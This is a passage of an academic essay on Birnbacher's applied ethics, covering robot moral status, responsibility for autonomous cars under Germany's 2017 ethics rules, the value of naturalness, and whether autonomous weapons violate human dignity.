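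Birnbacher finds that robots and animals have much in common. Most of the animals that animal protection deals with are farm or laboratory animals, which people breed for a purpose, much as they build robots for one. Both animals and robots behave partly autonomously, are vulnerable, can injure others and last only a limited time. Robots might one day reproduce, and their artificial evolution might lead to consciousness. Some cases fall in between, such as RoboRoach, a hybrid of cockroach and machine built in Tokyo in 1996. Robots obviously differ from animals in not being alive, but being alive is not among Birnbacher's conditions for direct duties.

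Birnbacher requires that the being be capable of consciousness and that it have interests in the weak sense, meaning interests it can have without being able to form a thought about them. He takes this weak sense from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. A calf with a broken leg has an interest in the pain stopping, although it has no concept of pain. A stricter definition would exclude most animals. The philosopher R. G. Frey, for example, argued in 1980 that animals have no interests because desires require beliefs and beliefs require language. Under Nelson's definition, a conscious robot would qualify even if it could not speak. A chatbot can write fluently about wanting to go on existing, but this does not establish that it has an interest unless it is also conscious.

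Animal ethicists most often claim that animals have rights against suffering, injury, killing and being treated wholly as an instrument. Claims to active help are much narrower and mostly concern animals in human care, whose keepers must by German law feed, tend and house them properly. A robot that could suffer would have as good a claim against torment as a dog. A right against killing applies less clearly, because a robot that its owner can restart, or restore from a copy, may lose nothing by being switched off. The right against being treated wholly as an instrument would cause the most trouble, since people build robots to be used. Because every robot is in somebody's care, a robot that could feel would have a better claim to upkeep than a wild fox has to food.

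Birnbacher finds the reasons for rejecting human-animal hybrids unclear. Opponents might want to protect the hybrid itself, which is also the aim of laws against breeding animals with painful deformities. Or they might object that hybrids blur the boundaries between species, as some reproductive techniques blur family relationships. He is more definite about cyborgs, saying that we should regard them as humans with all human moral rights, if only to minimise risk.

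Birnbacher presumably thinks that treating a person as a thing does far more damage than treating a thing as a person. This argument has the form of Jonas's heuristics of fear, so a utilitarian can accept it only if the stakes really are that unequal. They are for a patient with a brain implant, though hardly anyone doubts that she is human. A robot whose controller contained some cultured human neurons would be a harder case. Full human rights would prevent anyone from owning it or switching it off, which would be a considerable loss if it felt nothing. The argument also applies more widely than Birnbacher uses it. If doubt about a hybrid counts in the hybrid's favour, doubt about a wholly artificial machine should count for something too.

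### From function to feeling

Birnbacher regards uncertainty about robot consciousness as ethically relevant and expects it to last, but he uses an argument from induction to limit it. Suppose a robot has functional mechanisms that correspond to human ones, such as an internal state that is triggered by damage, interrupts what the robot is doing and makes it avoid the same damage later. In humans, that state is pain. He thinks that assuming the robot has a different experience, or even enjoys being damaged, would be hard to reconcile with the principles of inductive logic.

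This is a reasonable argument about what kind of experience the robot has, since no observation supports the added assumption that its feelings are reversed. But the argument starts from a robot that experiences something, which many people doubt, and induction helps much less with that question. Every being in which we have found both this mechanism and pain also had a nervous system made of living cells. These observations fit two hypotheses equally well: that the function is enough for pain, and that pain needs living cells too. A silicon robot would be the first case in which the two hypotheses led to different predictions, so the earlier cases cannot decide between them.

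It is easier to judge whether an animal can feel than whether a robot can. A dog shares our nerves, ancestry and much of our brain structure, as well as some of our behaviour. Robots lack this shared biology, so the comparison with animals is weakest on the question of whether they can feel. A robot's behaviour is also poorer evidence of feeling, because an engineer can make it yelp simply to please customers. In *Roboterethik*, the German philosopher Misselhorn (2019) notes that people readily attribute thoughts and feelings like their own to robots that look like humans or animals.

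Birnbacher could strengthen the argument with a further premise. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same work, the person would still report that everything felt as before. If experience depended on the cells, it would have to fade or vanish while the person sincerely noticed nothing, which Chalmers finds implausible. This supports the view that a machine would be conscious if it reproduced the brain's functions in fine detail. It gives little reason to think a robot is conscious if its mechanisms resemble ours only in outline. Even in humans, a rough resemblance to the mechanisms behind pain is not enough for feeling it, since a spinal reflex pulls a hand back from a hot stove before the person feels any pain.

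That leaves us with a probability, which a utilitarian can at least use in a calculation. If there is one chance in a thousand that a certain model of robot suffers when its battery runs down, and its maker has sold two million, the expected number of sufferers is 2,000. That might well justify a cheap design change. A theory of rights is harder to apply to such cases, because a being either has a right or does not.

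### Blame after a failure

The ability to suffer does not make a being responsible for what it does. Birnbacher holds that animals in general are not moral subjects, though he thinks exceptions are conceivable. Loh's article *Roboterethik*, which has the same title as Misselhorn's, describes a field of research on robots as moral agents. Researchers in this field ask how much freedom, understanding and empathy a robot would need to act morally.

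One proposal gives robots a quasi-responsibility, a status for machines that people could sanction or correct without regarding them as persons. Birnbacher suspects that its supporters are really asking a technical question about where sanctions and corrections work best when a robot misbehaves. He doubts that the new category makes it easier to assign responsibility after a failure.

If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the engineers will correct its software whether or not anyone calls the robot quasi-responsible. The pedestrian needs compensation, and the robot has no money. If the law required insurance in the robot's name, legislators would still have to decide whether the manufacturer, operator or owner pays the premiums. The animal model offers a simpler solution, although the talk does not spell it out. German law makes the keeper of a pet pay for the harm it does, even if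 the keeper was not at fault, without requiring anyone to regard the pet as quasi-responsible.

Misselhorn agrees that machines bear no moral responsibility but is more worried about the consequences. She holds that agents are responsible for an act only if they did it of their own free will, it would not have happened without them, they intended or at least accepted the result, and they knew the consequences or could have found them out with reasonable effort. Machines do not meet all these conditions, and they can also prevent humans from meeting them. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, could not predict its moves.

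Misselhorn takes the term "responsibility gap" from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who described it for military robots, though Andreas Matthias had written about such a gap in 2004. The gap arises when nobody programmed the machine to break the rules, and nobody could foresee that it would or control it once it had started. She thinks the argument also applies to autonomous driving. Human supervision does not reliably close the gap, because people cannot watch a machine for hours and then step in within seconds, and they depend on the machine for their information. It also seems unfair to hold a user wholly responsible for pressing a button when the programmers' algorithms determined what happened next.

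For cars, the condition about foresight is less often met than Misselhorn suggests. A manufacturer cannot foresee that one of its cars will hit a particular cyclist, but it can estimate how many cyclists its fleet will hit in a year. Birnbacher's dam engineer is in the same position. Somebody is therefore responsible for the size of the risk. If the risk was reasonable and a cyclist still died, there may be nobody to blame, just as nobody is when a sober and careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. The victim's family still needs compensation, but the law can provide that without finding a culprit. Misselhorn's argument still applies to learning systems that develop faults of a kind nobody could have estimated.

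Whether a robot has moral responsibility or moral rights depends on what it is like. Legal rights depend much more on lawmakers' aims, so Birnbacher holds that the conditions for granting them are less strict. A limited company can own land and go to court, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Jurists such as Clarence Morris in 1964 and Christopher Stone in 1972 proposed legal standing for animals and other natural things. But when environmental groups brought a case before the Hamburg Administrative Court in 1988 in the name of the North Sea's seals, the judges replied that German law protects animals for their own sake, but only by imposing duties on humans, without giving the animals rights they could assert.

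A parliament could thus make robots legal persons without first finding out whether they feel. It would need a practical reason, most obviously to settle who pays after an accident. If Birnbacher's doubts about quasi-responsibility are justified, that is a weak reason to grant robots personhood.

### Responsibility shared by everyone

Birnbacher took a different approach to accidents in "Fully Autonomous Driving: Where Technology and Ethics Meet", published in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2017. He wrote it with Wolfgang Birnbacher, who designed electronic systems at Ibeo Automotive Systems. As Cameron and Martinez (2018) summarise the reasoning in *Ethics, Safety, And Software Behind Self-Driving Cars*, the public usually accepts some risk from a technology in return for its benefits, and no precaution can remove the risk entirely. The two Birnbachers therefore ask, "How safe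 is safe enough? How safe is too safe?"

The second question is a reasonable one. A car that never went faster than walking pace would hurt almost nobody, but it would be useless. And if regulators held back a good system until it was perfect, people would keep dying in crashes it could have prevented.

The two authors then consider an "egalitarian decision algorithm" for conflicts on the road. Society would agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable and how cars should resolve conflicts, and passengers could not intervene. The authors write that this would be "a radical shift of responsibility from the individual to the public", because a car's owner and passengers would no longer answer for what it does. Cameron and Martinez illustrate the need for fairness with a car that must hit either a small vehicle or an SUV. If manufacturers programmed cars to hit the small one, people who could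 not afford a larger vehicle would face more danger.

The argument is convincing for passengers. Someone reading a newspaper in the back of a driverless taxi has no more influence on a collision than a train passenger has. But "the public" cannot act any more than "mankind" can, so by Birnbacher's own method the phrase must refer to the parliament that passes the rule and the authority that licenses the cars. A social agreement also covers only cars that follow it. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian because of a faulty sensor, the agreement does not cover that outcome, and the manufacturer remains responsible.

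### The German rules of 2017

The Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving (2017) divided responsibility along similar lines. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission in 2016, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, and it published twenty rules in June 2017. Birnbacher, who was not a member, spoke at its expert hearing in January 2017, where he and the theologian Peter Dabrock gave their views on ethical questions raised by new technologies in other fields.

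According to the Commission, accountability shifts from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The ordinary principles of product liability apply to damage caused by an activated driving system, and manufacturers or operators must keep monitoring and improving systems already delivered. If a driver can still override the system, it must always be clear who is in control, and the car should record each handover. The Commission's account is more precise than the shift to "the public", and it leaves manufacturers with a large share of the responsibility.

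When a collision is unavoidable, the Commission puts human life above animals and property. It strictly prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution. The interviewer in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* asked Commission member Christoph Lütge what a car should do if it must hit either a child or an older person. Under this rule, programmers may not make the car choose between them by age.

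The Commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One can reconcile the two provisions by asking what people would accept before they know where they will be standing. Suppose a car will hit five people unless it swerves and hits one. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5 in 6 risk of being hit if the car goes straight on and a 1 in 6 risk if it swerves, so everyone has reason to prefer a rule that makes it swerve. This reasoning fails when the risks are unevenly spread, as with a pedestrian on the pavement who never uses a car. For that case, the Commission adds that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

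Misselhorn still opposes such optimisation. To minimise harm, programmers must specify in advance whom a car will injure or kill in an emergency, which she compares with choosing targets for an autonomous weapon. She thinks this presupposes a duty to harm innocent people to prevent something worse. A utilitarian would accept that duty more readily than she does, but the comparison with a weapon is strained in any case. The makers of a weapon want it to hit someone, whereas every road user, including the eventual victim, benefits from a rule that makes being hit less likely.

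The Commission shares part of her doubt. It holds that programmers cannot standardise genuine choices between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find that he was not culpable, and that verdict depends on circumstances no one can list beforehand. This conflicts with the idea that society could decide in advance how to resolve such conflicts. The two Birnbachers can rightly reply that a car will do something in every emergency, whether or not anyone has thought about it, and that even a rule such as "brake and stay in lane" determines who gets hurt.

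Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung 2017) welcomed the rules and announced a legal framework to make the principles for unavoidable accidents binding. It also promised that nobody would be forced to use automated driving. In 2021, parliament wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into the Road Traffic Act. Engineers have since moved away from the choice between two victims. The Technical University of Munich (TUM 2023) reports that its researchers developed an algorithm that weighs the risks of thousands of possible manoeuvres in a fraction of a second. Most of the ethical decisions then concern small differences, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way.

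### Less harm than human drivers

The Commission would license an automated system only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, a condition it calls a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks do not rule out licensing, and introducing the technology may even be morally required.

The best evidence now comes from robotaxis in the United States. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has published comparisons in which its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The figures are the company's own, and they depend on which human drivers are used for comparison, but Waymo's cars would still meet the standard if the true reduction were only half as large. The comparisons are weaker evidence about deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to cover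 several hundred million miles before anyone can compare deaths with confidence.

The rule compares totals, although the Commission declares that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. A fleet would pass if it killed 50 people who would otherwise have lived and saved 500 others. Birnbacher's utilitarianism supports that result because it counts the 500 people saved, even though nobody will ever know who they were. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think a good total is not enough. Their further criteria include avoiding negligent driving by the computer, meeting requirements for particular kinds of risk and addressing questions of fairness.

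Negligence matters even when nobody is hurt. Suppose a driverless car enters a motorway section closed for construction and steers around the police cars holding back traffic. If it hits no one, the fleet's injury figures stay the same, but a human driver who did this could not excuse himself by citing a clean accident record. The Commission's rules allow for a response short of withdrawing the licence, since they include limiting automated driving to controllable traffic environments among the ways to prevent critical situations.

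## Whether nature or human dignity can rule out a technology

The German rules for driverless cars make the technology's acceptability depend largely on how much harm it does compared with human driving. But people who think a technology is contrary to nature or violates human dignity may consider it wrong however well it works. Birnbacher has examined both objections and doubts that either can settle a question so quickly.

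### Origin and quality

In *Natürlichkeit* (2006), published in English as *Naturalness* (2014), Birnbacher asks why everyday morality prefers the natural to the artificial. He distinguishes genetic from qualitative naturalness, where "genetic" refers to genesis, not genes. A thing is natural in the genetic sense if it came about without human action, and in the qualitative sense if it is like the things we find in nature. A reservoir with reeds and herons is artificial in origin but natural in quality. Cubes of the mineral pyrite are natural in origin but look machine-cut.

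Naturalness also comes in degrees. In a later encyclopedia article, also called *Naturalness* (2019), Birnbacher points out that people had killed off many of North America's large mammals before Columbus arrived, so even its nature reserves are not untouched.

Birnbacher calls the preference for natural things a "naturalness bonus". People fear natural hazards less than man-made ones and tolerate them more, often even when the natural hazards are preventable. The American President's Council on Bioethics did not object to parents choosing a child's sex by timing conception, but it had reservations about their doing so by sorting sperm, although the parents' aim and the result would be the same.

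Hardly anyone applies this preference for the natural consistently. We educate children instead of leaving them in their natural state, and we accept almost any artificial treatment that cures a disease. Many people allow breeders to alter the genes of farm animals but regard altering human genes as hubris, though both are equally unnatural. They must therefore be using another criterion to decide when naturalness matters.

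One way to define the natural is by nature's purposes. On this view, healing is natural because it restores what nature was aiming at, while enhancement is not. Birnbacher replies that nature as a whole has no goal, and that talk of its purposes makes little sense without a creator, in whom not everyone believes. Even if nature had purposes, someone would have to show why we should obey them, as Mill objected. Perhaps humanity's natural purpose is to overcome natural limits. Those who appeal to nature could instead define the natural as the normal or the morally right, but then calling an act unnatural merely repeats that it is wrong.

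These are strong arguments against naturalness as a value in itself. Birnbacher is less convincing about a related worry, that altering an embryo's genes restricts the freedom of the person it becomes. He answers that the alteration happens before there is a person with a will whose freedom could be restricted. But his own future ethics assumes that we can harm people who do not exist yet. If a landmine buried today can injure someone in fifty years, a genetic change made today might leave someone less able to make up her own mind. Whether any real alteration would do this is an empirical question, and the fact that the alteration happens before the person exists does not settle it.

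### What the preference is worth

Birnbacher calls naturalness a "proxy norm" because he thinks a preference for the natural often stands in for more defensible concerns. The norm can protect parents from pressure to carry out "quality control" on their children. It keeps planning out of parts of life, such as having children, where people value spontaneity. It also discourages untested techniques with unpredictable long-term risks, much as Jonas's heuristics of fear does. But each kind of protection has drawbacks. For example, parents who leave a serious hereditary disease to chance avoid a difficult decision, but their child may have to live with the disease.

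The book discusses a harder case, the restored landscape, under the heading "Faking Nature". Suppose a company mines some dunes and then rebuilds them so well that even a botanist cannot tell the difference. The dunes are again natural in quality but no longer in origin. The philosopher Robert Elliot compared such restorations to forged works of art, which are worth less than the originals even when they are perfect copies. Birnbacher doubts the comparison. We value Beethoven's symphonies partly because they were innovative, so a perfect symphony in his style written today would have doubtful value. The original dunes were not innovative, so the rebuilt ones cannot lose value in this way.

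Birnbacher allows two exceptions. A natural object's origin matters if the object is a monument to the past or if someone has grown attached to it. Replanting does not replace a favourite tree, just as the birth of a child does not make up for the loss of a loved one.

The philosopher Eric Katz, who reviewed *Naturalness* in 2016, had defended the opposite view in his 1992 essay "The Big Lie". He argued that restored nature is an artefact because people design it for their own purposes, whereas natural things develop without design. On this view, the dunes lose their independence from human control, and even a perfect restoration cannot give it back.

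Katz's argument avoids Birnbacher's objection, because dunes can be independent without being original. But on Birnbacher's want-regarding axiology, independence matters only if someone wants it. Many people do, and hikers might feel cheated if they learned that a contractor had built their wilderness. Birnbacher can count their wish for real wilderness, and he accepts that untouchedness may matter in special areas such as national parks. But he would also have to weigh that wish against the benefits of the mine, and Katz does not think the dunes' value depends on that calculation.

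### Dignity as a short list of rights

Dignity has more legal authority than nature. The German Basic Law declares it inviolable, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights invokes it. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) argues that the concept has succeeded because its content is open to interpretation and it does not depend on any particular metaphysical theory, so even fierce political opponents can agree on it. He adds that people want an absolute principle that stands above political controversy.

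The chapter examines whether dignity rules out autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer 2019) cites the Israeli munition Harpy as probably the best existing example. Christof Heyns raised the dignity objection in 2013, as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that such a weapon reduces a person to an object for destruction and leaves the victim no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro as calling for a prohibition. Asaro holds that the laws of war need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not, and that taking a life therefore requires a considered human judgement. Both would object even to a machine that obeyed the laws of war as well as soldiers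 do.

According to Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Birnbacher objects to "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity". People apply it to the human species, although only individuals have dignity in the relevant sense. They also equate it with the whole of morality, so that every wrong becomes a violation of dignity, or use it to express revulsion without saying what is wrong. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) draws from this the strict conclusion that it makes no sense to say that someone violated a person's dignity but none of their rights.

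Birnbacher therefore translates dignity into a tentative list of five rights that each individual has:

1. not to suffer severe humiliation or become an object of public contempt;
2. to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision;
3. to receive support in severe need;
4. to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
5. not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and with severe harm or a risk of it.

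Dignity covers only the minimum of each right, so an insult or an inconvenience does not violate it.

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled, on grounds of human dignity, that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. Haiden (2025) explains in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* that the state would be using the people on board as a means of protecting others. This comes under Birnbacher's fifth right. But the reasoning forbids an act rather than a technology, and it applies equally whether a pilot or a computer fires the missile.

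The list fits awkwardly with utilitarianism, which would in principle permit the shot if it saved enough people. Birnbacher could reply that these rights protect such basic interests that a firm rule produces more welfare than deciding case by case. Dignity would then be a very strong reason, but not the absolute one that many of its defenders want.

### Soldiers and the chance of mercy

Birnbacher thinks civilians are the only people whose dignity autonomous weapons could plausibly violate. He writes that soldiers are "part of the game", and that they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Zając objects that soldiers have rights too. The enemy may lawfully kill them, but not by treachery, and may not cause them unnecessary suffering or attack them once they have surrendered. Many soldiers are also conscripts who cannot opt out, so Birnbacher cannot exclude all soldiers on the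 grounds that they chose to take part.

His list can still be applied to them. Suppose an autonomous drone kills a conscript as he runs across a field. Nobody has exposed him to public contempt. He has lost all freedom, but a sniper's bullet would have done the same. How much he suffers depends on the warhead, not on who or what chose the target. If he is instead wounded and can no longer fight, the laws of war already protect him, and continued fire from a machine would violate them. His attackers have not used him as a means in the way a state would use the passengers on a hijacked plane. Zając argues that lawful force is aimed at people as threats, and that human soldiers also see their enemies this way.

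The machine does take away the chance that an enemy who could lawfully kill the conscript will spare him out of pity. Zając considers this the only valid dignity argument that does not reduce to some other objection. He still thinks it too weak to justify a ban, because mercy can harm others. In 1865, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant held back his artillery while Confederate troops fled Richmond across a bridge, and his own men had to fight the same troops over the following week. A utilitarian would also count the people whom frightened or vengeful soldiers kill when a machine would not have fired. On either view, the conscript has no right to mercy, although it has value.

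### Civilians and dread

Civilians have a stronger case because they have not joined the fighting and often cannot leave. Even for them, Birnbacher rejects Heyns's claim that giving machines power over life and death is demeaning in itself. But Sharkey reports that he accepts that the weapons can deprive civilians of a minimum quality of life (the fourth right), and that using the weapons against civilians treats people as a means to ends that are not their own (the fifth).

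Birnbacher's strongest argument is about the dread these weapons cause. Usually only one side has them. People on the ground cannot predict or understand what the weapons will do, and the weapons are poor at telling civilians from fighters and at keeping the damage proportionate to the military gain. A family living under this threat may suffer so much mental pain that Birnbacher compares its effect on their dignity to that of torture. He bases the comparison on the severity of the pain. The legal definition of torture also requires intent, as Perišić (2025) notes in *Killed by Robot or Human*, and an army may not intend the fear it causes.

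Birnbacher adds that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread. If an officer took over the decision to fire and nothing else changed, the family would hear the same aircraft overhead and, unless told about the change, be just as afraid. An autonomous system that defends a ship in the middle of the ocean, however, frightens no civilians. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that supporters of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Causing dread isn't such a property, though autonomy can make the dread worse if people know that no human is watching.

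Sharkey notes that Birnbacher acknowledges the many risks and problems of autonomous weapons and disputes only particular claims about dignity. He does not conclude that the weapons are acceptable. They may kill the wrong people, leave nobody to blame, and make it easier for politicians to start wars because fewer of their own soldiers will die. Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Sharkey discusses, fears that swarms of them could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would give its rivals a reason to strike first. A utilitarian who expected a ban to save lives could support it for these reasons, without appealing to dignity.

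### Whether dignity should lead the case for a ban

Birnbacher complains that people attribute dignity to the species. One of Sharkey's replies, which she credits to an anonymous reviewer, is that each decision to delegate a killing to a machine may violate the dignity of the person who dies. This answers the complaint because it requires no claim about humanity as a whole, but Birnbacher would still ask which right the machine has violated. His list does not include a right to have a human make the decision. He does say that the content of dignity can grow in response to new technology, as long as it remains continuous with what people already recognise, so his opponents could propose adding such a right. They would then have to show why it belongs among the most basic protections.

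Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. Because people also disagree about what dignity means, she advises campaigners not to rely on it alone. She is most convinced by the argument that machines do not understand situations. A soldier may realise that armed men are burying their dead, or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle, while a machine may register only people with weapons.

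Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first. They agree that machines cannot now distinguish reliably between civilians and combatants, but note that an argument based on this weakness may stop holding as the technology improves. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely so long as they spare civilians. The dignity argument covers both groups and does not depend on technical progress. Rosert and Sauer do not think its vagueness defeats it, since the laws of war also rely on vague terms such as "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". They also cite public opinion, including a 2018 survey in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed letting AI control weapons in war.

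Rosert and Sauer are right that vagueness alone does not make a concept useless. But lawyers can at least say that proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage. Rosert and Sauer say that a machine reduces its victim to a "data point", but they still have to explain why this wrongs the victim more than a missile fired at a blip on a radar screen does. Their survey shows that the argument is popular, and Birnbacher can accept that. He would weigh people's revulsion against the wish of possible victims to stay alive.

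In *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, the German moral theologian Koch (2024) looks for the missing explanation. He does not object to an autonomous robot removing an appendix if it is safer than a surgeon. He considers killing different because it is final and does not serve the person who dies. He thinks whoever kills should at least be aware of killing a human being, and a machine without consciousness destroys a person just as it would move a pile of stones. He admits that this argument rests on a moral intuition and "probably stands on shaky ground". He therefore advises the campaign for a ban to give weight to other arguments, especially security arguments.

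Haiden also thinks that the objection is really about consciousness, but he doubts that a killing by a non-conscious machine must violate dignity. Using such a machine may express disrespect, as a newspaper might by sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. But an act can express more than one thing, and a state might deploy a careful machine because it wants fewer people to die. He adds that surrendering to a machine reliably programmed to spare people could be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who may abuse their prisoners.

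Koch could reply that a reliable machine still does not recognise its victim as a person. That is true, but the officer who launches the weapon can know that people will die. Koch's requirement therefore counts most clearly against weapons sent to search wide areas for targets that no human has considered. It also raises doubts about firing artillery at a map square without knowing who is there.

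States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts. Rosert and Sauer found no mention of human dignity in the ten possible guiding principles the group produced in 2018. The group works by consensus, and the member states gave it until their 2026 review conference to agree on the elements of an instrument. The UN General Assembly has also discussed the subject since 2023. In her 2025 survey, Perišić found that states had still not adopted a binding instrument. She reports broad agreement that humans should retain some control over these weapons, but technologically advanced states want a looser standard than others.

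Perišić would require that a human can always approve or reject a target. This partly meets Heyns's and Koch's objections, provided that the person has enough time and information to make a real decision. It does much less for the families who live in dread, because an armed drone may still circle above their homes all day. To protect them, states would also need rules on where and for how long such weapons may be used, even when a human controls them.
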